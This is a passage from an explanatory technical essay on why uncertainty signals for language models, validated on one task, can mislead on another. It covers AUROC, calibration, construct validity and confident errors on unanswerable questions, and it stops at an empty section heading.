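# Why an uncertainty signal validated on one task can mislead on another

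## Uncertainty signals, abstention and how they are scored

An uncertainty signal is a number that helps someone judge whether to trust a language model's answer. Language models write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the signal may come from the probabilities of those predictions, from the model's internal activations or from the answers themselves. A system that uses such a signal usually has a threshold, and declines to answer when the signal falls on the wrong side of it. This is called abstention, and its purpose is to reduce errors by giving fewer answers. Researchers normally validate a signal on one kind of task, the source task, but it can mislead when someone uses it on another, the target task.

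A team might sample ten answers to each trivia question from a model, measure how much they differ, and find that high disagreement flags wrong answers well. It might then reuse this score in a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured such scores on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. With the model Mistral 7B, one measure of disagreement averaged 0.48 without documents, 0.05 with a deliberately irrelevant document, and 0.03 with a relevant one. The irrelevant documents did not make the answers more accurate. If the team's system declined every question that scored above 0.3, it would decline at most about one in six when the average was 0.05, because scores cannot be negative.

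The score measures how much ten sampled answers differ, whether or not the prompt includes a document. On trivia questions without a document, disagreement tends to accompany missing knowledge, but with one, the answers may agree just because they are all based on the same text.

### What each kind of signal reads

The cheapest signals use the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its own answer. "Answer confidence" here means a signal of this kind. Since the model produces an answer *y* to an input *x* token by token, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

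$$P(y \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_{<i},x)$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores, so many methods take the *n*-th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72, or 0.85 after this adjustment. Both scores measure how expected this particular wording was. If a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", each gets a lower score, though both are right. A false statement can also score high if it is fluent. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before.

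Sampling several answers gets around some of this. In its simplest form the signal is the share of samples that match the answer given. Semantic entropy is a refinement that works on meanings. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the procedure, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. A second model usually does the grouping, and puts two answers together when each implies the other. In the simple version in *HalluScan* (2026), $p_k$ is the share of samples in group *k*, and

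$$H=-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

If ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one, *H* is 0.80 with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all ten agree and 2.30 when no two agree. *H* measures how stable the answer's meaning is under resampling, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times also scores 0.

Another signal is stated confidence, the level a model reports when asked, either as a number or in words. Xiong and colleagues found that the numbers were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Words may also work better than numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 80 models, hedges such as "probably", scored by a second model, gave better results than stated numbers or token probabilities.

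*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two forms of self-evaluation that recur in later work. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown an answer it has produced and asked whether that answer is true. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on the model to predict P(IK), using labels from 30 sampled answers per question, but later researchers often just ask the model for this estimate.

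A model's report about its answer may not be about whether the answer is correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities, after calibration, tracked whether the answer was correct.

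A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict a label, such as whether the answer is correct. *Semantic Entropy Probes* instead trains probes to predict semantic entropy, which saves the computation that sampling requires. Training selects any features that predict the label on the training questions, so a probe should be compared with simpler predictors. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for correctness beat the best predictor built from the prompt alone by at most about three percentage points. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to output-side signals improved AUROC unevenly, by 0.0016 to 0.0596 across two models and two tasks. AUROC is a ranking score that runs from 0.5 for chance to 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

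Density-based signals measure how far an input's activations lie from those of training examples. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes them as good at spotting unfamiliar inputs, but in its tests most of them predicted answer quality poorly.

### Ten answers by hand

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and a signal gives each answer a score, with higher meaning more trustworthy. (For a signal such as semantic entropy, where high is bad, one reverses the sign.)

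| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Without abstention, the system answers six of the ten questions correctly. If it answers only when the score exceeds 0.65, it answers A to F. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is then 60%, and its selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct, is 83% (five of six). Raising the threshold to 0.82 leaves only A, B and C. Selective accuracy rises to 100%, but coverage falls to 30%, and the system withholds three answers that would have been correct.

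These quantities depend on what counts as a failure. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026), a study of questions about images, computes coverage the same way but counts the unanswerable questions that the system retains as failures. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues that the usual method, a threshold on one confidence score, treats such questions the same as wrong answers to sound questions.

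A threshold gives one point on a trade-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal ranks the answers across all thresholds. One way to compute it, which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) writes out, is to compare every correct answer with every wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}+\tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of correct}\times\text{number of wrong}}$$

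Six correct answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A, B and C each outscore all four wrong answers, which gives 12 pairs. E and F each outscore three (G, I and J), and H outscores two. The correct answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, or 0.83. This means that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one five times in six.

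### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.83. Calibration concerns their size: answers with a score of 80% should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of answers in the bin:

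$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{average score}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Calibration error is often computed with ten bins, but two are enough for ten answers. The five answers with the highest confidence average 0.85, and four are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. The other five average 0.50, and two are correct, so the gap is 0.10. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.075, which is fairly low.

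If the same ten answers instead had scores of 0.99 for the six correct ones and 0.95 for the four wrong ones, every correct answer would score higher than every wrong one. AUROC would be 1.0, and a threshold of 0.97 would accept all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. But the scores would be very poor as probabilities. The lower half would average 0.958 although only one of its five answers is correct, and the calibration error would be 0.38.

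The reverse happens if all ten answers score 0.60. They share one bin, and their average score equals the accuracy, so the calibration error is zero. But every correct answer ties with every incorrect one, so AUROC is 0.5, and at any threshold the model answers either all the questions or none.

The second signal also occurs in practice. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. The calibration error was only 0.064, the gap between 100% and 93.6%, but the stated confidence couldn't help identify the mistakes because it was the same for every answer.

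Kadavath and colleagues found something closer to the opposite when they trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic. Its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, higher than the 0.864 it reached on trivia. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised the arithmetic AUROC modestly, to 0.987, but cut the Brier score (the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better) from 0.194 to 0.042. The signal trained only on trivia had therefore ranked the arithmetic questions in nearly the right order, but its probabilities were badly wrong.

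Across the 80 models that Tao and colleagues tested, calibration error and AUROC were at best weakly correlated, and they were hardly correlated at all for the signal from hedging words. Users who will pick a threshold on labelled examples from the target task need a good ranking, which AUROC measures, and can tolerate bad probabilities. They also need calibration if they intend to read "0.9" as nine chances in ten.

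### The prediction-rejection ratio

AUROC requires a clean split into right and wrong, which suits trivia better than translations or summaries, whose quality comes in degrees. The prediction-rejection ratio avoids the split. One rejects answers one at a time, starting with the least trusted, and plots the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve (AUC) is then set between two reference points, rejection at random and rejection by an oracle that always removes the worst remaining answer:

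$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{signal}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 1 means the signal matches the oracle, 0 means it is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is worse than rejecting at random. For the ten answers in the table, averaging selective accuracy over the ten possible levels of coverage approximates each area. The area is 0.811 for the signal, 0.887 for the oracle and 0.600 for random rejection, so the ratio is (0.811 − 0.600)/(0.887 − 0.600), or 0.74.

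Vashurin and colleagues used this ratio to compare signals on question answering, translation and summarisation, and the ranking kept changing. The plain probability of the answer scored 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters but 0.26 on those longer than 210, while a signal based on agreement among samples scored 0.64 and 0.63. With instruction-tuned models, agreement was clearly better than stated confidence on trivia and on questions about conversations, but worse on the multiple-choice test MMLU. P(True), which had worked well for Kadavath and colleagues on a model with 52 billion parameters, was mostly no better than random on models with 7 and 12 billion.

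### From the source task to the target task

Each of these scores describes a signal on one set of questions, with one model and one definition of failure. The score can change a lot when the questions change. The trivia-trained P(IK) that did so well on arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

Even if AUROC is unchanged on a new task, selective accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall. Suppose each wrong answer in the table appears three times on a harder target task, with the same score as before. The signal now orders 60 of 72 pairs correctly, so AUROC is still 0.83. But at the old threshold of 0.65, the system answers eight questions and gets five right, so selective accuracy drops from 83% to 63%.

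What we can conclude about the target task from good performance on the source task depends first on what the signal has to detect on the target task. This may be missing knowledge, documents that do not support an answer, a question with no single right answer, or an input unlike anything in the training data.

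## Stating what the signal has to detect

People use the word "uncertainty" for several different problems, but each needs its own label to test for it and its own response.

| What is wrong | Label that tests for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks parametric knowledge (what it can answer from its weights, without documents) | Whether its answers without documents match a reference answer | Retrieve documents |
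| The documents lack evidence support | Whether a reader could justify an answer from the documents alone | Abstain, or search again |
| The question is ambiguous | Whether annotators find readings with different answers | Ask the user which one they mean |
| The question has no answer | Whether annotators find a false premise, or something nobody can know | Abstain and explain why |
| The input is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data) | Whether it comes from a different source than the training data | Hand over to a person or another system |

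These labels can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a user asks who won the men's football World Cup in 2010, and the system retrieves an article about the 2014 tournament. A model that answers "Spain" is correct, but the article doesn't support the answer. This would be a success in a quiz app but a failure in a legal search tool that has to back every statement with a document. The team with the trivia score had validated it against correctness without documents, then used it where answers needed to be supported by evidence.

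Most published validation covers only the first row of the table. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) examined 40 methods for measuring the uncertainty of language models. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limits, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcome itself (two patients can have identical symptoms though only one has the flu). Of the 22 benchmarks used in at least two of the 40 papers, only AmbigQA deliberately includes aleatoric uncertainty, through questions with several readings. Nearly half of the methods that require training were not tested on data unlike their training data. When a paper reports that a signal works, this usually means that the signal finds wrong answers to questions with one right answer.

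### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of personality and ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended property and not something else. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for properties that no single outcome fully defines.

They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, one can object that it might measure academic ambition instead. More evidence can help distinguish between these explanations. In the example, the test also correlates with another anxiety scale (0.68) and with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), but hardly at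 all with vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition unlikely.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the set of expected relations among properties and observations. A property gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a test of it should show the relations the network predicts. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should write down such a network before they build a benchmark. For example, the network could include the prediction that reasoning scores should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

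The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the property it measures exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports a particular use of a score, which gives less help in defining the property. The network approach also has a weakness, because when results contradict the network, the data alone can't show whether the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since methods for validating benchmarks are still immature.

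A network for an uncertainty signal can be short. If a signal measures missing parametric knowledge, it should be higher for facts that few texts mention and fall after someone trains the model on those facts. It should stay about the same when a user rewords the question or the system adds an irrelevant document. The disagreement score that Soudani and colleagues measured fell sharply when the prompt included an irrelevant document, so it fails this last test.

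### Why the source task cannot settle it

A high AUROC on the source task doesn't show which property a signal tracks. Suppose a validation set has 100 trivia questions, and the model has learned the answers to the 50 about famous people but not to the 50 about obscure people. One signal tracks whether the model has learned the answer, while another tracks only how rare the person's name is. Both separate the two halves perfectly, so both have an AUROC of 1.0.

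The target task also has 100 questions, but half of those about famous people ask for facts the model lacks, such as a grandmother's birthplace, and half of those about obscure people ask for facts it knows. The knowledge signal still has an AUROC of 1.0. The name signal falls to 0.5, because rare names now appear as often in the questions the model can answer as in those it can't.

Validation can even favour the wrong signal. Suppose the overlap on the source task is imperfect, so that 90% of the questions the model can't answer have rare names, and 90% of those it can answer have common ones. A signal that detects only rare names then has an AUROC of 0.90 and beats a noisy signal that does track the model's knowledge but scores 0.85. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the wrong choice look more certain. Questions on which name rarity and the model's knowledge don't match,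 such as hard questions about famous people, would help distinguish the two signals.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A researcher measures several properties, each by several methods, and examines all the correlations between the measures. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same property. Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement between measures of different properties.

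Several methods are necessary because any test score partly reflects the method used to obtain it. In data from the 1930s that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty. The courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have mostly reflected a general opinion of the child.

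A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with a test of something else. Three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the part of a general mental alertness test that used the same kind of task. This gave little reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

The same logic works for uncertainty signals, with AUROCs in place of correlations. In the invented table below, each column shows how well a signal separates cases with the problem from cases without it. Missing knowledge has two columns because the team tested it with two question formats.

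| Signal | Missing knowledge, written answers | Missing knowledge, multiple choice | No evidence support | Ambiguous question | Out-of-distribution input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Q | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| R | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Signal P deserves the name "knowledge uncertainty" because it detects missing knowledge well in both formats and stays near 0.5 elsewhere. Signal Q detects missing knowledge slightly better, but it also rises for ambiguous questions and unfamiliar inputs, so a high value doesn't show which problem the system has. Signal R has the best score in the first column and would rank first in a test on written answers alone, but it hardly works on multiple choice. It probably depends on something about written answers, such as their length.

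An AUROC far below 0.5 is also evidence that a signal is misnamed. A "knowledge uncertainty" signal with an AUROC of 0.20 for detecting ambiguous questions would be responding strongly to ambiguity, since it would usually be lower for ambiguous questions than for clear ones.

The cases in each column should also differ in only one respect. If the ambiguous questions are about more obscure topics than the clear ones, a good knowledge signal will score above 0.5 in that column. Some properties are correlated, since models tend to have less knowledge of unfamiliar subjects. A team should therefore write down the numbers it expects before it measures them. Researchers have measured parts of such tables, for instance with language models on unanswerable questions and image classifiers on ImageNet.

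*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The formats were multiple choice, exact matching of free answers, and grading by a language model. A team that validates a signal only on multiple-choice questions can't tell whether the signal depends on that format.

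### Errors in the label

Cronbach and Meehl warned that the outcome used to check a test may be no more valid than the test. The same could be true of the labels used to check uncertainty signals, which we have so far assumed are correct. Most of these labels come from benchmarks, and many benchmarks have had little validation of their own. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

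A label can mix two properties, as the BBQ benchmark in Desai and colleagues' data shows. BBQ tests for social bias. One passage says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. Wrong answers to such questions would be just as ambiguous if used to label whether a model can spot unanswerable questions.

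The label "correct" can itself be wrong, and the errors can favour particular uncertainty signals. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed this for answer length in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They tested eight signals on four models of about 7 billion parameters and four sets of questions, and computed each signal's AUROC under seven measures of correctness. The ranking of the signals changed with the measure.

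One popular measure, the F1 version of ROUGE-L, compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, and several earlier studies counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Extra words lower the score, and the models in this experiment were told to answer in a complete sentence. If the reference is "Paris", then "Paris" scores 1.0, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong.

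Wrong labels do limited harm if they have nothing to do with the signal. Let *a* be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *b* the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. The derivation by Santilli and colleagues then simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(a+b-1)\,(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)$$

If both shares are 90%, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. Both look worse than they are, but the better signal still ranks higher.

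The ranking of signals can change when a signal and the correctness label share a bias. Suppose a model gives four correct and four wrong answers, and two of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones are long. A signal that assigns higher confidence to short answers has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Now suppose the correctness measure marks the two long correct answers as wrong. Two answers are then marked correct, both short, and six are marked wrong, four of them long. The signal's AUROC rises to 0.83, although it still contains no information about which answers are true.

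The plain probability of an answer favours short answers. Santilli and colleagues tested token count and character count as signals in their own right. These did about as well as serious signals when the correctness measure used shared words or embedding similarity, but they came last when a language model judged the answers.

Four annotators assessed each of 450 answers, and their verdicts agreed best with those of two language model judges, one a large general model and the other trained to check factual consistency. A version of ROUGE-L that counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer avoids the length problem, but it marks a list of several cities as correct as long as Paris is among them. Judges can also share a bias with the uncertainty signal, especially if the same model produces both. Santilli and colleagues therefore advise checking a judge against human annotators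 before using it on a new task.

A team can add answer length to its table as a signal. If length has a high AUROC, the team has reason to read some of the long answers marked wrong. The labels may be faulty, or longer answers may really contain more mistakes.

### Lower confidence in easier questions

Some relations in a network follow from logic and need no label. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tests several of these with a set of measures called CoherenceBench. One test uses two-step questions, such as "When was the founder of this company born?" The easier version supplies the first step: "Jones founded this company. When was Jones born?" Confidence should not be lower for the easier version.

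Confidence here is the share of 16 sampled answers that matched the most common answer. With a Qwen model of 30 billion parameters, confidence was lower for the easier question 31% of the time. Smaller tests on five other models gave rates from 14% to 40%. Stated confidence was lower for the easier question in only 4.9% of cases, but this was because it was close to 100% for nearly every question.

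The signal with the 31% rate was also the best at finding errors on a separate set of factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for P(True), the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true. A signal can therefore rank answers well even if its values don't behave like probabilities.

But the 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose the model wrongly believes that Smith founded the company, and knows when Smith was born. It will confidently answer the two-step question of when the company's founder was born. When it learns that the founder was Jones, about whom it knows nothing, it should become less confident. Matta and colleagues count every such drop as a violation, but the rule applies only if the model had the right founder in mind. Some drops may also be due to chance differences between two sets of 16 samples. Matta and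 colleagues argue against this explanation, but their evidence comes from a test with reworded questions rather than two-step ones.

However, Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, applied several established methods to claims whose truth is not settled and found that the models' probabilities were incoherent, meaning they did not obey basic rules of probability.

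### When predicting errors is enough

If a signal predicts errors, a company that only wants fewer wrong answers can use it without knowing what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl accept similar reasoning about hiring tests. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks doesn't care whether they can handle blocks, as long as the score predicts how well they will work.

Matta and colleagues disagree, arguing that a signal that breaks the rules of probability can't reliably support decisions such as when to abstain. This seems too strong for abstention, which needs only a good ranking and a threshold set on labelled examples. Their own best signal ranked answers well. The argument is more convincing when a system calculates with the scores, for example by multiplying the confidence of each step to estimate whether the whole chain will succeed.

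The employer's argument works as long as the new cases resemble those used to validate the test. For an uncertainty signal, the model must be the same, the questions and prompts must be similar, and the errors must have the same mix of causes. The correctness label must also be sound, because a signal that predicts a faulty label may not predict errors.

The mix of causes behind the errors can greatly affect how many a signal catches. Suppose a signal catches 90% of the errors that come from missing knowledge, but only 10% of those that come from documents without the answer. If 90 of every 100 errors on the source task come from missing knowledge and 10 from poor documents, it catches 82. On a target task where only 20 come from missing knowledge and 80 from poor documents, it catches 26. The signal still detects each kind of error at the same rate, so a team that had measured the two rates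 separately could have predicted the drop, but not from the overall rate on the source task alone.

Elsewhere in their paper, Cronbach and Meehl describe a counsellor who has to predict how people will behave in situations where nobody has tried the test, and so needs to know what the test measures. Someone who moves a signal to a new task is in the same position until they have labelled examples from that task. Even then, predicting errors well may not be enough if the system has to choose a response. The system can't use a score that means only "this answer is probably wrong" to decide whether to search for more documents, ask what the user meant, or explain that the question has no answer.

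## Checking answer confidence on questions that have no answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why Einstein failed mathematics at school. He didn't fail it, so the question has no correct answer, and the chatbot should point out the false premise. Models are sometimes very confident in wrong answers, even on trivia. An uncertainty signal validated on trivia may therefore miss such questions, although a team might expect a model to be unsure of an answer it never learned.

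### Confident errors on ordinary questions

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's top answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the top answer was wrong and all the samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, a signal based on sampling may catch a smaller share of their errors.

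Tan and colleagues measured how well four signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

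The result for semantic entropy is expected, since a mistake repeated across the samples scores about zero and no correct answer can score lower. The drop in the other three signals is more informative because none of them uses the samples.

Different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one. So Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer and trained another probe on that model's activations. Combining the two probes raised AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

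*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether the model repeats them and whether it assigns their tokens high probability. Each combination suggests which signals could catch the error.

| Type of error | Same answer each time? | High token probability? | Signals that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | Yes | Sampling, or another model as judge |
| Entrenched | Yes | Yes | Only a judge with different training |
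| Confabulation | No | No | All three |
| Knotted | Yes | No | Token probability, or a judge |

On TriviaQA, the best signal of each type had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 with Llama 3 8B but only 0.65 to 0.68 with the larger GPT-4o. This could be because more of GPT-4o's remaining errors were entrenched.

The ICML paper *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uncertainty signals for language models measure internal consistency and can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently. It exempts raw token probabilities, ensembles of separately trained models and probes trained on correctness labels. The argument is convincing for signals based on sampling but weaker for P(True), which the paper describes as measuring how close an answer is to the centre of the model's beliefs. P(True) stayed above 0.5 on self-consistent errors in all eight of Tan and colleagues' tests.

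If the methods all measured the same thing, they should also pick out the same questions. Chen and colleagues compared the 10% of questions that semantic entropy marked as most uncertain with the 10% that P(True) marked as most uncertain. The number of questions on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 0.080, compared with about 0.053 for two lists drawn at random.

Models seem especially likely to make confident errors on questions that nobody can answer, and Chauhan reports a "universal blind spot" on such questions. The test used 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware benchmark, whose unanswerable questions include philosophical and subjective ones and ones beyond current science. A response counted as correct if it contained a hedge such as "I don't know". By this measure, GPT-4o made up an answer 90.6% of the time, and 13 of 15 signals had an AUROC below 0.5.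 The AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331 on SelfAware.

But these figures compare hedged answers with made-up ones. Chauhan left out SelfAware's answerable questions, so the test can't show whether a signal gives made-up answers less confidence than correct ones. A model may well classify "I don't know" as not a true answer, which would push P(True) below 0.5, but withholding a hedge for that reason would do little harm. The list of hedging phrases may also miss sensible replies such as "that depends on your values", in which case the test would count them as made up.

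### Correct, wrong and unanswerable questions

Wagner tested five models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions from SelfAware, with 150 of each kind for four models and 120 of each for the fifth. The models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters and answered each question once, in a few words. Wagner compared the answers with reference answers to divide the answerable questions into those each model got right and those it got wrong.

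Wagner then trained simple classifiers on two sources of information. One was answer confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first-token prediction. The other was the model's hidden states, its internal activations at the end of the prompt. For each source, one classifier learned to separate correct from wrong answers, and another to separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

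| AUROC | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, correct or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Answer confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden states, correct or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden states, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Answer confidence was fairly good at finding wrong answers in four of the five models, but poor at finding unanswerable questions in all five. Hidden states found unanswerable questions almost perfectly. In the three larger models, they also predicted correctness at least as well as answer confidence did, so they carry information about both answerability and correctness. The correctness figures are imprecise because the models gave few correct answers. For hidden states in Qwen2.5 3B, the 95% interval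 runs from 0.42 to 0.75.

Gemma's average scores help explain the pattern. In units of standard deviation, its answer confidence averaged 0.77 on questions it got right, −0.23 on those it got wrong and −0.05 on unanswerable ones. Its confidence was therefore about the same on unanswerable questions as on those it got wrong. The hidden-state score for answerability averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 on the same three groups, so it was nearly the same for wrong answers as for correct ones.

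The classifier might have grouped questions the model got wrong with those it got right only because both were labeled "answerable" in training. Wagner checked this by retraining the classifier without the questions the model got wrong. It still separated them from the unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 in every model. Because wrong answers and unanswerable questions produce different signals, Wagner proposes a separate threshold for each.

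### How much of the gap comes from weak models

The five models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, and this lowers the AUROC of answer confidence for answerability. If *a* is the model's accuracy on answerable questions, a share *a* of the pairs behind this AUROC contain a question that the model got right. Writing C for correct, W for wrong and U for unanswerable, we have

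$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answerable vs U}}=a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{C vs U}}+(1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{W vs U}}$$

Wagner does not report the two AUROCs on the right side of the formula for answer confidence, but the gaps between the average scores allow a rough estimate. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, Gemma's AUROCs are about 0.72 for questions it answers correctly and 0.45 for those it gets wrong. At its actual accuracy of 28%, the formula gives 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.45, or 0.53. At 90% accuracy it would give 0.69, although the signal would be no better at separating either group from the unanswerable questions.

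The same calculation for all five models gives the following.

| Model | Accuracy | C vs U | W vs U | Formula at actual accuracy | Measured | Formula at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
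| Qwen2.5 14B | 37% | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The estimates are close to the measured values except for Qwen2.5 3B. The two should differ somewhat, because the measured values come from a trained classifier that uses two features, and the normal curves are approximations.

Weak models therefore account for part of the gap between answer confidence and hidden states, but probably less than half of it. Even at 90% accuracy, answer confidence would score 0.22 to 0.33 below hidden states. This assumes that the two AUROCs on the right stay the same as accuracy rises, which they may not. A stronger model might have lower answer confidence on unanswerable questions, or it might generate more convincing answers to them.

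A team can avoid this problem by reporting the two comparisons separately. If it wants to give users only correct answers, the relevant comparison is between questions the model answers correctly and unanswerable ones, where Gemma's 0.72 is weak but better than chance. If it wants to tell users that a question has no answer, it also has to distinguish unanswerable questions from those the model gets wrong, and answer confidence is close to useless for that.

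### What the hidden states pick up

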